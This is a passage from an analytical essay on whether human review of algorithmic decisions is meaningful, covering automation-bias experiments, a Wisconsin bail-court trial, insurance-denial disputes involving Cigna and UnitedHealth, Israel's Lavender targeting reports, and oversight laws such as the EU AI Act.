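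The same doubt applies to a more alarming figure from Catalonia, where a program called RisCanvi rates prison inmates' risk of reoffending. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials there disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high-risk do reoffend. The officials may well be obeying the program blindly, but we can't tell from the 3.2% alone what they would have decided without it.

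### Measuring influence

In numbers, machine influence is the difference between two probabilities: how likely the human is to choose an option when the machine recommends it, and how likely the human is to choose that option in the same cases without a recommendation. If $r$ is the option that the machine favours,

$$\text{influence} = P(\text{human chooses } r \mid \text{sees } r) - P(\text{human chooses } r \mid \text{does not see } r)$$

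Researchers can estimate both probabilities by running the machine on every case but showing its recommendation to the human in only some of them.

Influence has a ceiling. A machine that decided alone would get its way every time, so it can change only those decisions in which the human would have chosen something else. Dividing by this ceiling gives the share of the machine's potential influence that survives human review:

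$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{influence}}{1 - P(\text{human chooses } r \mid \text{does not see } r)}$$

A survival rate of 0% means that the human agrees with the machine no more often than she would without its advice, and 100% means that the decisions are the same as if the machine made them alone.

Neither number separates cases where people followed correct advice, which is the purpose of the machine, from cases where automation bias did harm by leading them to follow wrong advice. A hospital or court needs to measure the two separately.

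In an invented example, Dr. Jones and Dr. Lee each review the same 100 cases like Jason's. HealthComp recommends either operating or waiting in each case, and it is right in 90 of them. Without HealthComp, the two doctors would do equally well.

| | Either doctor alone | Dr. Jones with HealthComp | Dr. Lee with HealthComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice as HealthComp when it is right (90 cases) | 78 | 88 | 80 |
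| Same choice as HealthComp when it is wrong (10 cases) | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Total agreement | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 96 | 80 |

Both doctors agree with HealthComp 90% of the time. Its overall influence on each doctor is also the same, at 10 percentage points, half of the 20-point maximum. But Dr. Jones catches eight of its ten errors, and Dr. Lee catches none. Correct advice makes Dr. Jones about 11 points more likely to choose correctly, and wrong advice doesn't affect her choice. For Dr. Lee, correct advice adds only 2 points, while wrong advice makes her 80 points more likely to make the same mistake as HealthComp.

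Dr. Jones does better with HealthComp's advice than she or HealthComp would alone, but Dr. Lee does worse with it than either would alone. Dr. Lee's patients would be safer if she ignored HealthComp, and safer still if it decided without her. The advice could make her decisions worse if HealthComp makes its mistakes in cases that look routine and she doubts it only in unusual cases, where it is right.

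### A randomised trial in a bail court

Researchers have measured influence in this way in a real court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they ran a randomised trial of a risk assessment at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge had to choose between a signature bond, which releases people on a written promise to return, and cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the procedure:

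1. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived.
2. For every case, court staff used the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation.
3. If the case number was even, staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation. If it was odd, they gave the judge neither.
4. The judge decided, and was free to ignore the recommendation.

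Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's choices with the formula's recommendations in 1,891 of these cases. The judge agreed with the formula in 69.9% of cases when its recommendation was not shown and in 75.5% when it was. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

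If the formula had decided alone, it would have changed 30.1% of the judge's decisions. So only about 19% of its potential influence survived, with a margin of error from roughly 6% to 32%. In this court, human authority clearly reduced the machine's influence. But the 5.6 points are a net figure, so the recommendation may have pushed the judge in the opposite direction in some decisions.

The judge was particularly reluctant to follow the formula's harsher recommendations. By the paper's counts, when the formula favoured cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in only 52% after seeing the recommendation.

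In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge's decisions in this trial matched 70% of the recommendations that the judge had *not* seen. *Man and Machine* mistakenly gives this figure as the rate at which judges followed the recommendations they received.

The judge seems to have been sensible to resist the recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as a mistake if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone on a signature who then missed court or committed a crime. They couldn't observe how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, but because cases were assigned to the two groups at random, they could still estimate the difference in error rates between them. The recommendations didn't make the judge more accurate. The formula alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates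 and violent crime, mainly by demanding cash unnecessarily.

In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the trial's final results, which show larger effects in some cases. Among people with the second-highest score for the risk of a new crime, signature bonds fell from 58% of cases to 45% when the recommendation was available. Yet people committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the recommendation and 27% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

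Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why outcomes didn't change. The scores didn't distinguish well between risky and safe people, and bail itself seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. A machine can influence decisions without affecting what happens afterwards, so unchanged crime figures don't prove that judges are deciding independently.

The tool in Dane County was a simple points formula, which gave the judge numbers and a recommendation but no argument. A judge might find it harder to reject a recommendation from a modern language model that writes a fluent argument for jailing the defendant.

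### Judging before or after seeing the machine's advice

Patients trust doctors more when the doctors judge a case before seeing the machine's suggestion. Agudo and colleagues tested whether judging first also prevents errors.

In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged whether three defendants were guilty, based on witness testimony. Participants then saw a rating of each defendant's guilt as high or low, which they believed came from an AI system. In the third case, the rating contradicted the testimony. Participants could confirm each rating or change it to high, medium or low. Half also gave their own judgement before seeing the rating, and the other half gave it afterwards.

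| Third case, in which the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 13.5% | 19.7% |

People who judged first gave much better initial answers. But when they then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, their accuracy fell by 23 points, and the remaining difference between the groups' final decisions could be due to chance.

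Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating, which Agudo and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't comply excessively. Judging from the figures, over 40% of each group chose "medium", which matched neither the AI's rating nor the testimony. A wrong recommendation can do harm even when people don't accept it, if it makes them too unsure to give the right answer. A court would miss this harm if it counted only how often its judges accept the machine's errors.

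The experiment had no group that answered twice without an AI, so some of the fall in accuracy may have come from asking people the same question twice. Each person also saw only one wrong rating, which came last, after two correct ones that may have built up trust.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine clearer cases, three of them with wrong ratings. This time participants gave their own judgement on a scale from 0, a low probability of guilt, to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 among those who judged first. Again, the benefit of judging first didn't carry over to the decision about the AI's rating, where only 31.3% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

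Seeing the AI's advice before making a judgment may help people when the advice is correct. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who saw the advice first were right in both of the cases where the AI was correct, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. This benefit did not appear in the second experiment.

Other studies have found more benefit in having people judge before they see the machine's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who predicted defendants' behaviour before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were more accurate than people who saw it first or not at all. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing healthier meals were less easily misled if they answered before seeing the AI's advice, though it still misled some. Judging first probably helps a little, but it can't be a court's only protection.

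### Simulated drone strikes

Some people give in far more easily than the Wisconsin judge did. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put participants in charge of a simulated drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Each trial worked as follows:

1. Eight aerial images flashed past, each for 650 milliseconds and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians.
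2. One image came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.
3. A robot gave its own opinion, which was random and contradicted the participant half the time.
4. The participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Assuming they would have kept their first answers without the robot, 57% of its potential influence survived in the first experiment and 65% in the second, about three times the share in the bail court.

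Participants' formal authority over the missile did little to protect the people on the ground, because they identified targets less accurately after the robot disagreed with them. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72.1% before they heard from the robot to 53.8% when it disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance.

Participants may have had good reason to switch. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, they couldn't look at the images again, and they never learned who had been right. In the second experiment they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, 3.78 to 2.85 out of 5, and anyone who believes that should usually defer. Their mistake was believing the robot was better, even though a partner that contradicted them half the time should have made them suspicious. Those who kept their answers had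 been more confident from the start.

Holbrook and colleagues didn't include a human adviser, so their results can't show whether people defer more to a machine than to a person. They also point out that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and their participants were students and online volunteers.

People followed wrong advice much less often in the aircraft experiment with West Point cadets, which is closer to the military. Kahn and colleagues analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. They estimate that when the AI was wrong, a cadet had about an 8% chance of changing an answer to match it, compared with 18% for a member of the public.

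The cadets also responded to the right information, which was how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference.

How much people know about AI may also affect their reliance on it, though not linearly. In the original survey of the public, Horowitz and Kahn found that those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make army officers trust it more without making them better at catching its errors.

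### Doctors with wrong advice

Professional expertise doesn't prevent people from deferring to a machine. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

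| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the mammograms and were free to disagree with the suggestion, yet even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when it was wrong. But the table exaggerates the harm, because it compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists reflects both the loss of helpful advice and the harm done by wrong advice. Separating the two would require a group that received no suggestions.

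Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a no-AI baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested AI-trained physicians who could choose whether to consult a language model. Some received advice with deliberate errors and the others received error-free advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower in the group with flawed advice. Because both groups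 had AI advice, the difference measures the effect of the errors, not the effect of exposure to AI, as the newsletter describes it. Physicians with no AI might also have scored below 84.9%.

### When the machine gives reasons

Explaining a recommendation should help people reject bad advice, because it gives them reasoning to check, but it can also make the bad advice more persuasive.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied this with moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Their 165 participants in Russia formed four groups. One answered without hearing other opinions. A second answered on a video call after hearing several actors give the same scripted answers. A third heard an AI give those answers, and a fourth heard the AI add a sentence or two of justification, such as that an option would save more lives. In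 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what most people consider right.

On the researchers' scale, where a lower score means more conformity, people who heard the AI's reasons scored 1.23, compared with 1.56 for those who heard only its answers and 1.12 for those who faced the human majority. Giving a sentence of moral philosophy as a reason apparently made the AI about as influential as a group of people.

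Much of the agreement with the human majority was insincere. In that group, 56% of spoken answers differed from participants' private written answers, compared with under 3% in either AI group. Venerina and colleagues infer that people who heard the AI's reasons really changed their minds. That is plausible, although people have little reason to feign agreement with a machine.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each group had only about 40 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority. The paper's description of the score is also confusing. It says the reference answers came from the group that answered alone, but then a lower score would mean less conformity, not more. The main test compares the three influenced groups only with each other, so it shows that reasons added to the AI's influence but not how large that influence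 was.

People distrust AI as a moral adviser, as Myers and Everett found, but its advice may still influence them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military dilemmas, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants who did what the robot advised gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. They may have reached those conclusions independently, or the robot may have influenced them without their noticing. Venerina and colleagues cite research by Krügel and colleagues in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had affected them. People's own accounts may therefore be unreliable evidence of how much a machine influenced them.

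Seeing the machine's reasoning doesn't necessarily help experts catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, then saw a language model's answer and tried again. When its answer was misleading, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse. Their third attempts, after they had read the model's full reasoning, were no better, though the estimates are very imprecise.

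### Overriding good advice

Human authority also lets people reject a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The rate for cadets is less clear than it seems. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly every trial with AI advice, including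 those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

If so, a cadet who answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer counts as having rejected correct advice, because the researchers defined following advice as switching to it. The 45% would be weak evidence about aversion to algorithms. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable, since a participant who switched to the AI's wrong answer clearly followed it.

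Evidence from medicine suggests that people often fail to benefit from a machine's good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, physicians with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Most of what it could have contributed never reached the final diagnosis. Some physicians may have rejected its good answers, and others may never have seen them because they asked the wrong questions.

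Judges' overrides have a mixed record. *Man and Machine* describes research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seem to have noticed relevant facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges whose overrides made things worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that departures from an algorithm's sentencing advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. If few recommendations survive review, judges are deciding for themselves, though not necessarily well.

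### Why authority is not enough

The Wisconsin judge, the drone operators and the radiologists all had the final say, but the judge remained largely independent of the machine, much more so than the operators and radiologists. Something other than authority must explain the difference.

How much reviewers deferred to the machine probably depended partly on what other information they had. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family. The drone operators had only a fading memory of an image. The cadets could check each aircraft against a guide, and they seldom followed wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping* reports the same tendency in medicine, where people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

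But the radiologists could see the whole mammogram and still followed wrong suggestions. Having the image doesn't mean an inexperienced reader can check the rating, because reading the image is the difficult part. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have persuaded them that checking was unnecessary. The judge had less reason to trust the formula, because it kept recommending cash bail for people the judge would have released.

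Experts can catch a machine's errors when the errors are easy to recognise. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 trial, general cardiologists worked with a language model called AMIE. Clinically significant fabrications appeared in 6.5% of its responses, but the cardiologists identified most of them, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used AMIE. Many of the fabrications were easy for a cardiologist to spot, such as a feature of a heart scan that the scan report never mentioned. A plausible but wrong judgement about how suspicious a mammogram looks is harder to catch, because there is no such discrepancy to notice.

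## What makes human review more than a formality

Researchers could measure the machine's influence in the bail court because staff withheld its recommendation in half the cases. Evidence about human sign-off elsewhere comes mostly from leaked documents, lawsuits and anonymous witnesses, and the organisations involved dispute most of it.

### Three disputed cases

In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test "not medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors had signed the denial letter. ProPublica found that she had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

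She could work so fast because a program called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and flagged any mismatch. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. According to internal documents, they signed over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PXDX was little more than a lookup table, so token review doesn't require sophisticated AI.

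Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, that doctors did not reject claims unexamined, and that nobody lost care, because the reviews came after treatment. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. The claim about faster payment is hard to reconcile with Cigna's decision to add a nerve test to the list after estimating, in a 2014 internal presentation, that this would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save $2.4 million.

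Patients sued Cigna in California, arguing that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, The Hospitalist reports. The case was still going in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

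The second case concerns nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Their lawsuit alleges that the company denied care by using the tool in place of its doctors. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool only guides care planning, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, and that the lawsuit has no merit (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

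The 90% error rate that many posts about the case attribute to nH Predict is misleading. Potter traces it to the complaint, which says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the complaint's figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. High reversal rates aren't unique to this tool, since private Medicare plans as a whole lost more than 80% of appeals against refusals of advance approval in 2023.

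No court has yet decided whether the tool or the doctors made the decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The contract claim rests on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to supplant doctors' judgement, and what the company's internal AI review board had found (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company does not have to hand over the source code. The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around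 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

In the third and most serious case, the Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that the army had used software called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The article, excerpted by Longreads (2024), says that early in the war officers could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Common Dreams quotes the same officer as saying that he had "zero added value" beyond his stamp of approval. The magazine also reported that the army knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Checking a target's sex would catch an error only when Lavender had marked a woman.

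The IDF rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to predict whether somebody is a terrorist. Human Rights Watch (2024), by contrast, describes a tool that rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. According to the IDF's current description of its procedures, updated in October 2026, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

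The dispute resumed in September 2026 with the film *NAZA*. CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that 24 anonymous members of the military or intelligence services gave testimony for it. i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reports a military official's reply that targeting has seven stages and that the witnesses had worked only in the first. That is a fair reason to question whether they could know what happened later, but in the army's own description, analysts and intelligence officers identify the target, and the later steps mostly concern whether and how to strike. If those steps don't re-examine who the person is, a mistaken identity can be caught only before they begin.

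Both sides could be partly right, because the army mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the systems. The army's first criminal investigations into its troops' conduct in Gaza focus on two other incidents, according to Associated Press's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of 5-year-old and paramedics* (2026).

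### An independent judgement, and time to form it

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the machine's answer has her own conclusion to compare with it. Otherwise, she can only ask whether the machine's answer looks plausible, and wrong answers often do. This is a good reason to have her judge first, but experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit can disappear once she sees the answer.

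Judging first also takes time. A doctor with 1.2 seconds can't read a file, and an officer with 20 seconds can't weigh intelligence from several sources. The problem is obvious in these extreme cases, but it is harder to say how much time is enough. PNHP's copy of a later ProPublica story describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval of treatment. Debby Day, a former medical director, said colleagues had told her they couldn't do the work well in that time. Four minutes may be enough for a simple request and far too little for a complicated one, and the reporting includes no measurement of how many errors a longer review would catch.

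Proper review is also expensive. At five minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours to review, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PXDX, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Much of the saving came from skipping review, so an organisation that adds real review to such a system may see little reason to keep the system.

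### The evidence, and the competence to use it

More time doesn't help a reviewer who can see only the machine's conclusion. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent to them for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's sex. The Wisconsin judge, who had other evidence, deferred to the machine far less than the drone operators did, although their tasks were very different.

The evidence a reviewer needs depends on which judgment could be wrong. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of targeting software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. An officer must know whom the law allows him to attack, whether a particular man is such a person, and whether that man is the one in the house. Phone records might support the conclusion that the man is a lawful target without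 showing that he is the one in the house.

Access to the records doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although they could hardly have shown one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and found it justified. The outside doctor may have been more competent, or may have reached a different decision because of not working for Cigna.

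Professional skill helps, but it isn't the same as skill in overseeing a machine, as the radiologists misled by wrong suggestions show. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines the skills, motivations and biases that judges would bring to overseeing decision-support systems under the EU's AI Act. Banks concludes that the task is too big for the judges who use the systems to do alone, and proposes a different way to involve judges in oversight.

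Judges have trouble detecting a tool's systematic errors partly because they see one defendant at a time. If a tool overstated the risk by 10 percentage points for people who had recently moved house, no single file would reveal it, because a person with a 30% risk and one with a 40% risk look much the same, and either may behave well on bail. Finding the error requires a statistician to compare predictions with outcomes across thousands of cases, using data that no judge has at a hearing. Judges can still say which errors matter most and notice facts that the tool ignores.

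### Authority to refuse, at no personal cost

Reviewers need the authority to refuse, because without it their signatures only record that they were present. All the organisations in the three cases say that humans had authority over the decision, but the drone simulation showed that authority alone can achieve little.

Formal authority also means little if using it gets people into trouble. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news site STAT that managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinicians' own judgment, though an average across many patients would leave more. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. The March 2026 order covers evaluations, pay and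 discipline for the staff who recommend care, so the trial may show how much the target constrained them.

A company can deter reviewers from overruling a machine without explicitly penalizing refusal. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared, and a doctor who stopped to open files would have fallen behind. Day said that Cigna threatened to fire her for working too slowly. Cigna has said that it expects its doctors to carry out thorough and independent reviews, but doctors can see from their dashboards that it measures speed instead. Fear of being blamed for overriding a correct machine can also deter reviewers.

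This evidence consists of documents and testimony, mostly from people in dispute with the companies. A cleaner test would assign some reviewers a speed target and others none, give both groups the same wrong recommendations, and count how many each group caught.

### Records that show whether review catches errors

An organisation could meet all the conditions above and still not know whether its reviewers catch errors. Appeals are a poor substitute for checking, because few people make them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to contest a PXDX denial. In Gaza, the reported 10% error rate is for the software and doesn't measure how many of those errors the officers stopped.

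A better method is to draw a random sample of the machine's recommendations, including those that nobody contested, and have independent experts decide each case from the full file. The organisation can then see which recommendations were wrong and what its reviewers did with them. But the sample has to be large. If the machine errs in 5% of cases, 200 cases contain about 10 errors. A reviewer who caught five of them might have a true catch rate anywhere between 19% and 81%. Estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 errors, and therefore about 2,000 cases.

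Planting errors is a relatively easy way to test whether human reviewers catch mistakes. An insurer could add 100 deliberately wrong denials to its doctors' queues, count how many the doctors stop, and withdraw the rest before any letter goes out. An army could do this only with simulated targets, and officers who recognise a simulation may take more care than usual.

### Green's case against oversight policies

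In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. He draws from this the more damaging conclusion that requiring oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the human appears to be a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the human reviewer. This criticism goes further than the warning about human-washing, because it also applies to agencies that sincerely expect the review to work.

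Green would therefore shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan.

The first part of the argument is too strong if it means that people can never oversee a machine, since the Wisconsin judge and the cardiologists who worked with a language model did so fairly well. But these successes don't justify the policies Green criticises, because nobody could have predicted them just from knowing that a human had to review the output, a requirement the radiologists in the mammogram study would also have met. This supports Green's remedy of testing oversight in the setting where people will use it.

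### What the rules demand

Lawmakers have begun to write some of these conditions into law, though unevenly.

| Rule | Who must be involved | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | To understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and be able to override or stop it |
| California's SB 1120 | A physician or other clinician competent in the medical issue | To consider the patient's history and circumstances before denying care |
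| Arizona's HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | To review each denial individually, using independent medical judgement |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators of weapons | To exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a full list of what makes human review more than a formality. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose suitable overseers. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for AI used in settings such as courts, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act also exempts military systems, so it would not cover software like Lavender.

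California's law, in force since January 2025, and Arizona's, in force since July 2026, both require more than a doctor's name on the letter. A doctor who must consider a patient's history can't do so in 1.2 seconds, and Arizona also bars the medical director from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. But state laws don't cover every insurance plan. The judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they were based on.

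The January 2023 version of the American weapons directive is the vaguest. It doesn't define an appropriate level of judgement or require a human to approve each target. Because it applies to weapons, software that only proposes targets seems to fall outside it. It does require that operators be trained and have controls they can readily understand.

None of the four sets a minimum time for a review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Enforcement is difficult without records of how long reviews take and how many errors they catch. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with rules that already existed in 2023. Yet PXDX, which a former executive said Cigna's lawyers had approved, had been running for more than a decade before journalists obtained the internal spreadsheets.

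### When less review is better

All this assumes that human intervention improves decisions, and sometimes it makes them worse. Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A conscientious reviewer overrides it 100 times, correcting 40 of its errors but also replacing 60 right answers with wrong ones:

$$\text{errors after review} = 50 - 40 + 60 = 70$$

A reviewer can catch 80% of a machine's errors and still make the final decisions worse than the machine's own, if she also rejects enough of its good advice. When there are only two options, overriding helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides, which is harder to achieve when the machine is more accurate. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch would reward her for making decisions worse, so it must also record the good advice they reject.

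This is a strong argument for light review where the machine has proved more accurate at the decision itself, but a weaker one where the machine predicts something else. A tool like nH Predict can correctly estimate how long similar patients have stayed in rehabilitation and still be wrong about how long Gene Lokken needed to stay. Greater accuracy also can't settle a question about values, such as how many civilian deaths a commander may risk to kill one militant.

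Even a brief sign-off can give people something to appeal. Van Terheyden had a letter with a doctor's name and a reason on it, and he could contest the reason until an outsider overturned the decision. The families suing UnitedHealth have a contract claim because the company had promised that people would decide. They would not have that claim if it had openly said that software made the decisions. A light review with an easy appeal may therefore suit thousands of small claims, particularly if the software can only approve them and a clinician must study any it would deny.

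That arrangement depends on people appealing, and most don't. Sick or elderly patients may not have the energy, and many people will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble. It also depends on being able to undo the mistake. Cigna eventually paid for van Terheyden's blood test, but a later review can't reverse an operation on Jason or a missile strike, so in those cases the reviewer has to catch the error before she signs.
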